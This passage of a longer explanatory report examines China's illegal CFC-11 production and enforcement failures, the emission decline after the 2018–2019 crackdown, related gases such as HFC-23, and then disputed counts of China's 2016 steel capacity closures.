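Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. The process is simple and cheap enough for small operators, which the Chinese government listed among the obstacles to enforcement, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). Another was that sellers could find customers through ordinary e-commerce platforms.

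The Chinese government described three hidden plants to the treaty's members in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019). In July 2018 officials found two sets of production equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, in a workshop behind a seafood processor in Dandong, Liaoning province. The workshop had no production records. A second site, in an idle building of a machinery company in Mengzhou, Henan, held 32.6 tonnes of the raw material and 29.9 tonnes of finished CFC-11. In May 2019 officials found a third site in an unused workshop of a resin maker in Bo'ai county, also in Henan, with about 70 tonnes of raw material and 13 tonnes of CFC-11.

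None of the three was in Shandong or Hebei, where emissions had risen most. This fits what sellers had told the callers about CFC-11 being transported between provinces, since much of the gas escapes where workers make foam rather than where it is produced.

Monitoring the raw material would have been far easier than searching the country for rooms behind seafood processors. Only sixteen enterprises in China produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, according to the same government account. Making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year would have required about 45,000 to 78,000 tonnes of it. Smuggled imports or unregistered producers could have supplied part of that, but if even half came from these enterprises, a very large quantity was leaving sites that the ministry already knew about. Yet the ministry did not require these sites to install continuous meters until 2019.

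The gas went from the hidden plants to blenders, known in the trade as system houses. Polyurethane foam is made from two liquids. The "black agent" contains a reactive chemical called an isocyanate. The "white agent" contains polyol, which the blender has already mixed with other ingredients, including the blowing agent. When workers combine the two liquids, the reaction gives off heat that boils the blowing agent, and the foam sets around the bubbles. A factory does this in a mould or on a production line, and a building crew can do it on site with a spray gun.

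Minghe made this kind of pre-mixed polyol. The court estimated that only about 3 tonnes of CFC-11, or 0.36 percent of what Minghe had bought, escaped during production, so an inspector checking for fumes at the blender would have found very little. Nearly all the rest left the factory in the product. If CFC-11 makes up a tenth of the foam's weight, as Perry assumed for the charity, this one company supplied enough for about 8,500 tonnes of foam.

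Mislabelling also helped hide CFC-11. According to Cooling Post, one representative told the callers that agents containing CFC-11 could be exported labelled as HCFC-141b, and a factory admitted keeping a stock of the legal chemical "just for show" in case of inspection. Because of false labels, a small foam maker may not always have known what was in the drum, although most of the companies the callers reached clearly did.

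Some of what the sellers said is hard to believe. One said that only large companies such as the appliance maker Haier would use HCFC-141b, and estimated that the market held ten times as much CFC-11. Caixin reported that China's production quota for HCFC-141b was just over 60,000 tonnes a year, so the estimate implies more than 600,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. The world made about 400,000 tonnes a year at its peak. Firstpost's *Factories in China still using illegal ozone depleting CFCs* reports that another source claimed its factories could make 40 tonnes of CFCs a day, whereas the Shandong plant had averaged a little over 3. The sellers knew their own business, but their guesses about the national market deserve little weight.

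### Fifty licensed producers and thousands of foam makers

The MEE issues production quotas and caps the country's total capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals. Firms must register production, sales, use, recycling and disposal, and local agencies inspect them regularly and make unannounced spot checks. China has gradually concentrated legal production in around 50 companies, which inspectors visit often. Yang thinks this part of the system works well, and there is no sign that the licensed producers resumed making CFC-11 on a large scale.

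Foam makers were harder to monitor than the producers. Most are small or medium-sized firms that each use modest amounts of blowing agent, and Yang argues that watching them as closely as the producers would not have been worth the cost. Registration did not cover the full supply chain. The white agent also arrives already mixed, so an inspector has to test it to know which blowing agent it contains.

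Regulators had not expected a banned gas to come back, and Yang reports that they lacked procedures, equipment and suitable penalties to deal with it. The ministry did not tell six agencies to build up the capacity to detect ozone-depleting substances in industrial products until January 2019. The law was also unclear. It prohibited production without a permit, but no firm could hold a permit for CFC-11, so in September 2019 the ministry had to issue a legal opinion confirming that the prohibition covered substances China had already phased out.

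The penalties were small. Firms that were caught faced confiscation and a fine of between 5,000 and 1 million yuan, according to Cooling Post. Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, reported for the state newspaper China Daily that officials recorded 44 cases of illegal use of ozone-depleting substances between 2010 and the middle of 2018, or about five a year in a country with some 3,500 foam makers. If only one foam maker in ten was breaking the law and every case involved one of them, an offender's chance of being caught would have been about 1 in 70 a year. Even with the maximum fine every time, the expected fine would have been some 14,000 yuan a year. At the seller's price difference, a workshop would save more than that on 15 tonnes of CFC-11, and Minghe was buying nearly 37 tonnes a month.

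This estimate is rough and leaves out the confiscation of stock, but the actual fines were well below the maximum. After the first national inspection drive in 2018, six firms paid a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 each. Minghe could have recovered the average fine in a little over six months.

### What officials had already found

Chinese officials had known for years that some illegal production existed. The ministry's International Environmental Cooperation Center told Hou that between 2010 and the middle of 2018 the authorities had uncovered 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances and five of illegal sale, besides the 44 of illegal use. Fourteen of all these cases involved CFC-11, and they account for the 84 tonnes destroyed. (Caixin describes all fourteen as production cases, which would make the record of catching users even thinner.)

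These national figures look low beside the fifteen illegal makers that Shandong alone had shut by 2015. If the two counts use the same definitions, Shandong accounted for more than half of the illegal manufacturing that China uncovered in eight and a half years. The province may have been the centre of the trade, or its officials may have looked harder than those elsewhere.

Officials there also understood why the trade they had reported in 2016 continued. Shao Changying, who headed compliance at the provincial environment office, gave two reasons in his 2017 article in the trade journal *Polyurethane Industry*. According to Caixin, they were that CFC-11 was cheap to make and that offenders ran little risk of punishment. The charity published much the same diagnosis a year later. Anyone at the ministry who followed the foam industry could have read Shao's article, although nothing shows whether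 the people responsible did.

### "The market is only so big"

China first responded publicly at the treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018. Its delegate said that the charity had used uncorroborated data from unreliable sources, gathered through social media, and asked the other parties to condemn the charity's "baseless accusations". China praised the scientific paper but suggested that scientists could in future notify governments informally before publishing.

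The charity had given China the names of ten companies on 19 and 22 June and nine more on 6 July. At the meeting, Yang recorded the delegation's report that by mid-July officials had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine of the nineteen, were waiting for a test on one, and were still investigating nine. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London later wrote to the Guardian newspaper that twelve were clear, one had CFC-11 and six remained under investigation. Officials had also found two enterprises making CFCs.

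A clean inspection in July 2018 proves little about whether a firm used CFC-11, because the story had been in the news since June and a firm that kept legal chemicals to show inspectors could have moved the illegal ones in an afternoon. It is not public whether the twelve companies that Beijing cleared included any of the three whose foam later tested positive for CFC-11.

China's tone had changed by November, when its delegation told the next treaty meeting that the country's monitoring system for these chemicals was "extremely weak". Yet in May 2019, when Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, the ministry's centre told Hou that large-scale use of CFC-11 was "impossible". The foam industry's association had compared sales of legal blowing agents from 2011 to 2017 with foam output and found that they matched.

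Hu Jianxin of Peking University raised the economic objection, telling Caixin that "the market for polyurethane is only so big." Caixin's rule of thumb is that foam makers release about one tonne of gas for every ten they use, so extra emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year imply the use of about 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11, more than China's entire quota for HCFC-141b. Hu asked who could be using so much, and where.

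The figure of 70,000 tonnes is uncertain because it depends heavily on how much gas escapes during manufacture. Perry put the loss at about a quarter for foam sprayed on site. If all the CFC-11 had gone into sprayed foam, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would require only 28,000 tonnes of it. Leaks at the hidden plants would reduce the figure further. HCFC-141b is also only one of several legal agents. Perry estimated China's rigid foam output at 2.7 million tonnes. If blowing agent made up a tenth of that weight, the total would be roughly 270,000 tonnes, which could include 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

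The association's comparison would be a serious objection only if its figures covered the whole industry, and workshops that bought an illegal gas had good reason to keep their purchases and sales out of the records. If both the gas and the foam made with it are missing from the statistics, the remaining figures will still match. The centre gave China Daily the association's conclusion without its data, so outsiders could not check which firms the association had counted.

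The ministry also pointed to its inspections of 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018, which found CFC-11 in raw materials at only ten. But according to the government account that UNEP circulated, inspectors tested products at just 394 of the companies, and only some batches. Ten in 394 is still a low rate, about 2.5 percent, though these firms had just read about the scandal in the news. Minghe kept buying CFC-11 throughout the inspections and for months afterwards.

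The quantities that officials seized look tiny beside every other measure of the trade.

| CFC-11 | Tonnes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seized and destroyed across China, 2010 to mid-2018 | 84 | Hou |
| Found at the two Henan sites, July 2018 and May 2019 | 43 | UNEP |
| Minghe's purchases, August 2017 to June 2019 | 850 | InforMEA |
| Output of one Shandong plant, November 2011 to October 2012 | 1,102 | Caixin |
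| Increase in eastern China's yearly emissions, 2014–2017 against 2008–2012 | 7,000 ± 3,000 | Rigby and colleagues |
| Secret production worldwide, per year, 2013–2018 | 40,000 to 70,000 | TEAP's modelling, from UNEP |

(Caixin gives 129.9 tonnes for the CFC-11 that the ministry seized in 2018. The government's own account and China Daily both have 29.9, so the larger number is probably a misprint.)

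The seizures in the first two rows total 127 tonnes over more than nine years, while Minghe alone bought over six times as much in less than two years. But seizures measure only the stock on hand when officials arrive, and an illegal producer sells what it makes as fast as it can. The fourteen CFC-11 cases yielded an average of 6 tonnes each, which the Shandong plant could make in two days. One would therefore expect small seizures whether the trade was small or enormous, so Beijing could not use them to show that it was small.

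A better test is whether enough hidden plants could have existed to make 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes. That would take about 33 to 58 plants the size of the Shandong plant, running all year. That's a lot of plants to hide, which makes the doubts of Hu and others easier to understand. But the number isn't absurd for a country where one province had already closed fifteen illegal makers, especially as some of the production may have been outside China.

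Doubts about the air measurements don't make Beijing's claim that large-scale use was impossible credible either. Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration told Caixin that there were too few monitoring stations and that the estimate could be wrong by nearly half. Rigby's margin of error was already almost that wide, with a lower end of 4,000 tonnes a year. Even at that level, and even if all the CFC-11 went into leaky sprayed foam, China's workshops would have been using about 16,000 tonnes a year. The treaty's technical panel, which included two members from China that year, also thought the alternative explanations weak, and concluded that past production, including the gas in old foam, was unlikely to account for the emissions (TEAP 2019). The Chinese government had called its own monitoring extremely weak, so it had no good basis for ruling out large-scale use.

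### Were local officials protecting the foam makers?

Some testimony suggests that local officers warned factories about inspections. One company representative told the charity's callers that when the municipal environmental bureau ran a check, "our local officers would call me and tell me to shut down my ..." Caixin reported that staff at a Hebei insulation factory said they were tipped off about central government inspections, and that workers then piled up the materials and hid them. Local officers were apparently hiding factories from their own superiors, which is a form of local protectionism. The speakers thought they were talking to customers and had no obvious reason to invent this.

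But the warnings may have had little to do with CFC-11. Inspectors in those years were mostly looking for smog and other visible pollution, and the representative complained in the same conversation that the government was going too far with environmental protection in general. An officer who tips off a factory protects it against every kind of inspection, even if he doesn't know it uses CFC-11.

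Shandong's record is also hard to reconcile with local protection as the main explanation. The province closed fifteen illegal producers and let an official describe the problem in a trade journal, which is unlikely if it wanted to shield its foam industry. Counties and townships may have behaved differently. But even an honest county inspector in 2016 would probably have missed most of the illegal use. He would have had no standard method for testing the white agent and no nearby laboratory to send it to, and the drum might have been labelled HCFC-141b. The central government, not county officials, was responsible for the weak penalties and the unmetered carbon tetrachloride plants.

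Officials' ignorance of the scale of illegal use therefore explains more of the record than their protection of firms does. Officials in Shandong knew that illegal use was common, and the ministry had a list of cases, but nobody had estimated the total by testing foam from a random sample of firms or by checking where the carbon tetrachloride went. Both were possible with ordinary laboratory methods, and the charity did the first on a small scale, with three samples.

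A shortage of inspectors is plausible because there were so many small firms, which is also the reason Yang gives for light supervision. But there are no figures for how many inspectors in Shandong or Hebei dealt with these chemicals or how often they visited a foam maker. There is just as little evidence about collusion. China's account to the treaty's members mentions suspects whom the police arrested or were pursuing over the three hidden plants, but no official punished for shielding them. The summary of the Minghe judgment mentions none either. Either there was little collusion to punish or the investigators did not look for it.

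## The crackdown of 2018 and 2019 and China's record since

Beijing began its first nationwide search for CFC-11 in August 2018, three months after the scientists published. By October inspectors had visited 1,172 companies, found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them, and uncovered two hidden production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas between them. A second drive ran from June to August 2019. Yang reports that the two drives covered every province and that officers carried portable detectors. Inspectors could now test a drum of white agent on the spot, without relying on its label or a laboratory. They tested products from more than 1,000 foam makers and blenders. The government's count for the first drive was only 394 companies tested, so most of the testing must have come in the second.

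The crackdown produced meagre results, even though most of the companies EIA had contacted admitted using CFC-11. Almost three years after the emissions were discovered, Chinese enforcement data still did not match EIA's findings or explain the scale of the emissions, according to its briefing *Unexpected CFC-11 emissions*.

Minghe, the Zhejiang blender that had kept buying CFC-11 throughout the first drive, was caught in the second. Hou (2020), in *Nation sees 1st criminal verdict for pollution harmful to ozone*, reported that a county court had sentenced its legal representative to ten months in prison, the first criminal verdict in China over pollution from an ozone-depleting substance. InforMEA names him as Qi Erming and gives the offence as polluting the environment. The court found that he knew CFC-11 was banned. It fined him 50,000 yuan and the company 700,000, and confiscated the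 1.4 million yuan of profit. Police also arrested suppliers from Shandong, Henan and Jiangsu. In what appears to be the same affair, a court ordered an insulation maker in Deqing, which had tried to destroy the evidence, to pay over 460,000 yuan for the ecological damage, according to ClientEarth's *China's first climate change public interest case could herald new era*.

Even without those damages, the company lost about 2.1 million yuan, well above the roughly 850,000 yuan it had probably saved by using CFC-11. A firm that expected to be caught would not have used it. The New York Times (2021) found signs of a real crackdown in policy announcements, industry reports and court judgments, although the government kept denying that there had been a serious problem.

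### Rules meant to outlast the campaigns

Inspection drives end, so the measures the government left in place matter more. The MEE opened a hotline that pays informants, which makes sense in a trade where every worker at a blending plant may know what is in the drums. It also published inspection guidelines and, in 2021, a technical standard for detecting ozone-depleting substances in industrial chemicals. Companies now need authorisation before they enter the market. The government has also been preparing a network of air monitors that could detect these gases, which would let Beijing discover illegal emissions without help from abroad.

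The most useful change may be the meters that the ministry has required since 2019 at the sixteen plants producing carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. The system will only work if the plants don't falsify the readings, and earlier experience with chimney instruments at Chinese power plants is a reason for caution. Unlike smoke, however, carbon tetrachloride is bought and sold, so inspectors can compare a producer's output with its customers' purchases.

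In 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, amended the main regulation on ozone-depleting substances. According to Yang, the amendment substantially raised the penalties, added new categories of violation, and wrote into the regulation the ministry's earlier opinion that the ban on unlicensed production covers chemicals China has already phased out. That closed a gap in the law, but the higher fines probably matter less than they seem to. Minghe was saving roughly 440,000 yuan a year. If an offender's chance of being caught was still about 1 in 70 a year, the fine would have to be around 31 million yuan to cancel the saving, compared with 4.4 million if the chance was 1 in 10. Deterrence therefore depends largely on detection, and on the threat of prison, which a company can't treat as a business expense.

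### The fall in emissions

Air measurements are a much better guide to the crackdown's results than seizures. A NOAA fact sheet (2021) summarised two new papers, one on global emissions and one on emissions from eastern China.

| CFC-11 emissions (Gg a year) | Global | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

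Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10 ± 3 Gg below their 2014–2017 average. Most of the drop was in Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where emissions had risen. Global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019. By early 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining by 1.0 percent a year, faster than at any time since measurements began in the late 1970s. Emissions had fallen before the pandemic slowed the world economy, so the pandemic did not cause this decline.

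The global levels differ a little from those in the 2018 paper, which gave 54 Gg for 2002–2012 and 67 Gg for 2014–2016. The periods and methods both differ. The first paper relied on NOAA's measurements, while the later analysis combined them with those of a second network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). The later analysis also used an average atmospheric lifetime for CFC-11 of 56 years instead of 57.5. In the simple calculation used earlier, that change alone adds between 2 and 3 Gg a year.

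The later analysis also estimated how much shifts in air circulation had distorted each year's figures and corrected for it. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, these corrections averaged about 5 Gg a year in one of the models. None of this changes the 2019 decline much.

In 2018, Montzka and colleagues allowed that shifting winds might account for about half of the apparent rise, in which case eastern China could have caused nearly all of the rest. Chipperfield and colleagues now think it unlikely that the winds had so large an effect. After the correction for air circulation, the global rise is still 13 ± 7 Gg, and eastern China's share of it is 60 ± 40 percent. That range includes almost the whole rise, but the best estimate is that a good part of it came from somewhere else, and nobody has identified where.

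Emissions from unidentified sources outside eastern China also fell. Global emissions in 2019 were 17 Gg lower than in the elevated years, and eastern China accounts for 10 Gg of that drop, which leaves about 7 Gg from elsewhere. If some of the unidentified sources were in inland China, Chinese inspectors could have acted against them directly. Any foreign foam makers using Chinese CFC-11 would have lost their supply when the Chinese plants closed, and the publicity may have frightened producers in other countries into stopping.

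Some of the illegal gas has not yet escaped. NOAA estimates that the bank of CFC-11 in eastern China is 75 Gg larger than before 2013 (range 46 to 112), with nearly all of the increase presumably in insulating foam. If that foam leaks about 3 percent of its gas a year, a typical rate for the global bank, it will release over 2 Gg a year at first. Such leaks could have made up nearly half of eastern China's emissions in 2019, and inspectors can do little about them except recover the foam when buildings are demolished.

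A return to the emissions level of 2008–2012 does not prove that illegal production has stopped. Emissions should have declined after 2010 as the CFC-11 left in old foam ran down, and some of the emissions in 2008–2012 were probably illegal already. NOAA estimates that global emissions in 2019 were still between 2 and 24 Gg above what they would have been without unreported production. Chipperfield and colleagues give a wider range of 1 to 50 Gg. The ranges are wide largely because it is uncertain how fast old foam and cooling equipment leak and how long CFC-11 survives in the air. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* describes the same difficulty.

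Still, the damage was limited because the emissions did not last. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the extra gas emitted up to 2019 to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide, and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. These estimates exclude gas that will leak from the new foam later.

### Did exposure cause the fall?

The simplest explanation is that foreign scientists exposed the problem, Beijing sent inspectors, and the trade collapsed. The timing fits, since NOAA dates the faster decline in the global concentration of CFC-11 to mid-2018, when the scientific paper, the undercover calls and the first inspections came in quick succession.

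Eastern China's emissions of two other gases began to fall one to two years before its emissions of CFC-11 did. Carbon tetrachloride escapes from plants that make CFC-11, and so can CFC-12, a related refrigerant that the same reaction usually produces. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12 dropped suddenly around 2016. Its emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose from 6 Gg a year in 2011–2012 to 10 Gg a year in 2014–2017, and began to fall around 2017. NOAA concludes from all three gases that CFC production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018. If so, part of that decline came before anyone outside China had published anything about the production.

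Production can fall before emissions do, because CFC-11 escapes mainly where workers use it. Blenders and foam makers with CFC-11 in stock could have kept using it for a while after their suppliers closed. But a delay of one or two years would have required very large stocks, and Chinese officials never found any. Minghe, founded only in March 2017, had no trouble finding CFC-11 for nearly two years, which also suggests that the trade wasn't shrinking.

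The two gases are also imperfect evidence of CFC-11 production. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, a plant making CFC-11 loses between 0.3 and 5 percent of its carbon tetrachloride to the air. Even at 5 percent, eastern China's extra 4 Gg of carbon tetrachloride emissions would mean hidden plants there used 80 Gg of it a year, enough to make about 71 Gg of CFC-11. That is slightly more than the top of the treaty panel's estimate of secret production worldwide. Either the hidden plants leaked far more than expected or much of the carbon tetrachloride came from other factories. If much of it came from other factories, its fall in 2017 is weaker evidence about CFC-11.

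CFC-12 emissions are an imperfect sign of CFC-11 production, because a plant can run the reaction to make CFC-11 with very little CFC-12. Eastern China's CFC-12 emissions fell around 2016, but the global total fell most sharply between 2018 and 2019, by 38 ± 15 percent, when CFC-11 emissions also fell.

If production in eastern China really did decline early, environmental inspections are an obvious possible cause. Shandong had been closing illegal producers for years, and Beijing's central inspection teams began visiting the provinces in 2016. Operators of unlicensed chemical plants would have had good reason to fear inspections even if nobody was looking for CFC-11. This explanation is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that the inspections closed enough hidden plants to matter.

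Producers may also have moved inland. Two of the three hidden plants that officials found in 2018 and 2019 were in Henan, and sellers had told the charity that some producers regularly changed location. If pressure in Shandong drove plants to the interior, the stations in Korea and Japan would have recorded less carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China, while foam makers in the east kept releasing CFC-11. That would fit the order of events even if national production did not fall before 2018. This is only conjecture, and three plants are far too few to test it.

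The yearly estimates for CFC-11 can't distinguish a sudden drop in mid-2018 from a gradual decline that began earlier. NOAA describes eastern China's emissions in 2018 as between the 2014–2017 average and the 2019 level. If emissions had stayed at 15 Gg a year until the end of July and then immediately dropped to 5, the average for 2018 would have been just under 11 Gg. A steady decline that started in late 2017 could give the same average.

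Most of the fall in emissions must have come before the second campaign began in June 2019. If emissions had stayed at 15 Gg a year through May, those five months alone would have released more than 6 Gg, which is above the estimate for the whole year. The campaign may have kept the trade from recovering, and it caught a large buyer, but it can't have been the main cause of the decline.

Exposure probably caused a large part of the fall in the use of CFC-11, though some production may already have been declining for other reasons. The data cannot separate the effect of the 2018 inspections from that of the publicity that came with them, but the distinction makes no difference to the ozone layer. A foam maker who read in June that foreigners were naming companies might have switched blowing agents before any inspector arrived.

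Emissions fell sharply within about a year of the news. Such a fast fall is hard to explain if the ban had failed because of determined local protection or indifference in Beijing. It fits the view that Beijing had not known, or had not tried to find out, how large the trade was. Enforcement was also easy in this case because a legal substitute cost only about 1,000 yuan a tonne more. Most workshops could obey the ban and stay in business, and no county had much to lose.

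The Chinese government also had something to gain from acting. At the meeting in July 2018, Japan said it might be hard to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing the gas. China had received more from the fund than any other country. China's delegation condemned the charity's report that month, but its government invited the charity to discuss enforcement later that year, and invited it again in 2019 for International Ozone Day. Yang argues that China's inspections, reports and seminars reassured the other parties enough for China to avoid formal blame or a penalty.

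### HFC-23, methyl bromide and chemical feedstocks

Since then, scientists have found other gases at higher levels than governments' reports suggest, and China is again a suspected source. These cases differ from CFC-11 because the treaty permits some of the emissions.

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, the refrigerant whose emissions first pointed to eastern China. HFC-23 does not destroy ozone, but Cooling Post gives its warming effect as 14,600 times that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) and requires producers to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". According to the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), global HFC-23 emissions in 2023 exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. That is equivalent to some 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

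The excess is a global figure, so it does not show how much came from China. Yang describes China as a primary suspect whenever irregular emissions appear, because it is the world's largest producer of chemicals covered by the treaty. When the United States proposed a decision on HFC-23 in 2024, China submitted its own draft, and the parties negotiated a text between them. Even emissions traced to a Chinese plant might not be a clear violation, since the owner could argue that destroying more was not practicable. A government that reported destruction that never took place would be harder to excuse.

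Under the Clean Development Mechanism, an earlier scheme that let factories in developing countries earn carbon credits, producers could be paid for burning HFC-23. Yang recounts that some deliberately made more of the gas so they could be paid to burn it.

Yang also mentions rising methyl bromide, another ozone-depleting gas, among the 2023 and 2024 detections that raised suspicions of illegal emissions in China. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that the treaty bans for most purposes but still allows for killing pests in traded goods. Air measurements don't show how the gas was used, so an increase could come from illegal use or from more permitted fumigation.

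The largest of these problems is legal. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, which factories convert into other products such as plastics or newer refrigerants. Governments accepted this because industry estimated that only about 0.5 percent would leak, and because a company that let its raw material escape would lose money. *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026) describes a study published in *Nature Communications* that April, which put the actual leakage at about 3.6 percent. The use of these feedstocks also grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, according to Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. If leakage stays at its present rate, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state in about 2073 instead of 2066. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts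 the delay at six to eleven years.

This delay is much longer than the one from the illegal CFC-11, and it can happen without any country breaking the treaty. The study's published summaries give only global figures, with no share for China. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, an important feedstock, give a rough idea of that share. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, eastern China emitted about a quarter of the world total in the mid-2010s, or 10 of roughly 39 Gg a year. Some of the 10 Gg probably came from illegal CFC-11 plants. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen back to nearly 6 Gg, about 15 percent of the same total. These figures leave out the rest of China and every other feedstock.

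In September 2026, Beijing announced that it had done more than the treaty required. Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) quotes Xu Bijiu, a vice minister of ecology and environment, as saying that China had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances since joining the treaty, more than half of the total for all developing countries. He said China had exceeded its targets under the Kigali Amendment, which cover HFCs, although the headline refers to ozone-depleting substances. China's first obligation under the amendment was to freeze HFC production and use at a baseline level from 2024, with cuts to follow.

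Xu said that since accepting the amendment in 2021 China had reduced production by the equivalent of more than 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and use by 759 million, compared with the baseline. This may well be true, because the MEE controls large licensed producers better than the rest of the industry, and a freeze is a modest first target. But like the claim that CFC-11 production had ended, it is about production on the government's books. It does not cover feedstocks, and it cannot show where the unexplained HFC-23 came from.

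### What the treaty's members changed

The parties responded to the CFC-11 case mainly with requests for information. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat says they adopted decisions reminding governments of their duty to report and of the need to combat illegal activity. They also asked the treaty's scientific panel to find the gaps in atmospheric monitoring and suggest how to close them. Yang notes that monitoring is limited in Africa, South America and much of Asia.

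Progress on new stations has been slow. By July 2021 the European Union was leading a pilot project to identify possible sites for one additional station, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2021* (2021). In 2024 the parties approved $400,000 to assess whether potential sites were suitable, since a station must be downwind of the industry it monitors. Building the stations and running them for decades will cost much more.

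The parties have also discussed illegal trade, and Yang thinks these talks may lead to a licensing system for controlled substances. Licences would make it easier to notice when one country's recorded exports don't match another's imports. They would be less help in detecting CFC-11 that a blender had mixed into polyol and labelled as HCFC-141b, unless customs officers tested the drums.

None of these changes gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a Chinese workshop. The treaty still depends on governments to investigate their own firms, and on scientists to notice when governments fail to do so. Yang warns that illegal production can move to places with less monitoring. A producer who left Shandong for a province out of range of the stations would lower eastern China's estimated emissions, even if he sold as much CFC-11 as before.

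## Steel: closures on paper and the induction furnaces

Steel is a harder test than foam of whether local governments will carry out an order that hurts them. A county could lose all its foam workshops with little economic harm, but a steel mill may be its largest employer and taxpayer. Dialogue Earth's *Efforts to cut steel capacity not working* cites a review that found the central government had already tried to cut capacity five times between 2003 and 2014, while output rose 2.7 times.

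### The order of 2016

The next big attempt came in February 2016, when the State Council called for cuts of 100 to 150 million tonnes of crude steel capacity within five years and issued a similar order for coal. Capacity is the amount a plant could make in a year, whether or not it is running. By then the industry could reportedly make over 300 million tonnes of steel a year more than it could sell, according to Mizuho Bank's summary of the order. The order stopped approvals for new projects. According to Steel Technology's *China details plan to combat steel overcapacity* (2016), it also told local governments to close outdated plant and deal faster with "zombie firms", companies that can't cover their costs and survive on loans or subsidies.

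The planning commission divided the cuts among thirty provinces and all the large state-owned steel companies, with a first-year target of 45 million tonnes, according to Kallanish's *China NDRC confirms capacity reduction target* (2016). The larger steel provinces then named the mills they would close, mostly ones with small furnaces, and superiors began to judge provincial officials on the closures. Bai and Butterworth, in *Chinese steelmaking capacity reduced in 2016 not increased*, a commentary for the consultancy CRU, saw this as a reason to expect the provinces to meet their targets. The ban on CFC-11 had no yearly target and did not count in officials' reviews.

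A local government still had good reasons to keep a mill open. The commission expected the cuts to displace 180,000 steel workers, according to Steel Technology's *China to cut steel capacity by 45 million tonnes this year* (2016). At that ratio of one worker per 250 tonnes, a mill with a capacity of a million tonnes a year would employ about 4,000 people. Beijing set aside 100 billion yuan to help pay for layoffs in steel and coal, but this does not replace the tax a mill would have paid in later years.

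Closures elsewhere also made it more profitable to stay open. In November 2016 the State Council's own research centre listed rising steel prices among the programme's difficulties (DRC 2016). The price of hot-rolled coil, a basic sheet steel, rose by nearly 70 percent that year, according to *Chinese steel output rises*. A province that closed working mills gave up profits to its neighbours just as those profits were returning, so the cheapest way to meet the target was to close plant that had already stopped running.

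### Counting the closures

The government reported that China cut more than 65 million tonnes of steel capacity in 2016, well above the target of 45 million (China Daily, 2017). Greenpeace East Asia (2017) commissioned Custeel, a Chinese steel consultancy, to find out how much of the closed plant had been running. Custeel drew on government and company documents and its own surveys, and put the closures at 85 million tonnes. But 73 percent of that (74 elsewhere in Greenpeace's press release) was already idle, so mills had closed only 23 million tonnes of working plant. They had also restarted 54 million tonnes of idle plant and opened 12 million tonnes of new plant. Greenpeace concluded that operating capacity, meaning plant in production, had risen by 36.5 million tonnes.

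Those parts add up to a larger rise:

*54 + 12 − 23 = 43 million tonnes*

Rounding can explain at most 1.5 million tonnes of the difference, since each of the three numbers could be off by half a million. *Chinese steel output rises* gives the restarts in the same study as 49 million tonnes. That would make the net rise 38 million, which is just close enough to 36.5 for rounding to explain the gap, so the 54 is probably a mistake. Custeel itself complained in March 2017 that the report contained inaccurate definitions and calculations, but did not specify which figures were wrong. Greenpeace promised corrections. Custeel runs a platform led by the steel industry's association and funded by large steelmakers, so it may also have had commercial reasons to distance itself from the conclusion.

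Analysts also disagreed about how much capacity had closed. Tan (2017), writing for the price-reporting agency S&P Global Platts, put the closures at over 80 million tonnes, of which only about 30 million had been idle. Bai and Butterworth counted 67 million tonnes that companies had actually eliminated, of which perhaps 44 million had been idle.

| Capacity closed in 2016 (million tonnes a year) | Total | Already idle | Operating |
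|---|---|---|---|
| Government | over 65 | not given | not given |
| Greenpeace East Asia | 85 | 62 | 23 |
| Bai and Butterworth | 67 | 44 | 23 |
| Tan | over 80 | about 30 | about 50 |

Greenpeace and CRU therefore agreed on how much working plant had closed but disagreed about the restarts. Bai and Butterworth estimated that companies had shut 60 million tonnes of capacity in 2015 because they were losing money. Nobody had demolished those mills, so in their view neither closing nor reopening them had changed China's capacity. They subtracted only permanent closures, added new plant such as Baosteel's works at Zhanjiang, and calculated that capacity fell by about 60 million tonnes in 2016. The same method applied to Greenpeace's figures gave a fall of about 79 million.

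Both sides can be right, because operating capacity can rise while total capacity falls. Demolishing an idle furnace has some value when prices are rising, because the owner can no longer restart it. But it doesn't reduce the steel or smoke that mills are producing at the time. Output in the second half of 2016 was 3 percent higher, and three quarters of the restarts were in Hebei, Shanxi and Tianjin, near Beijing.

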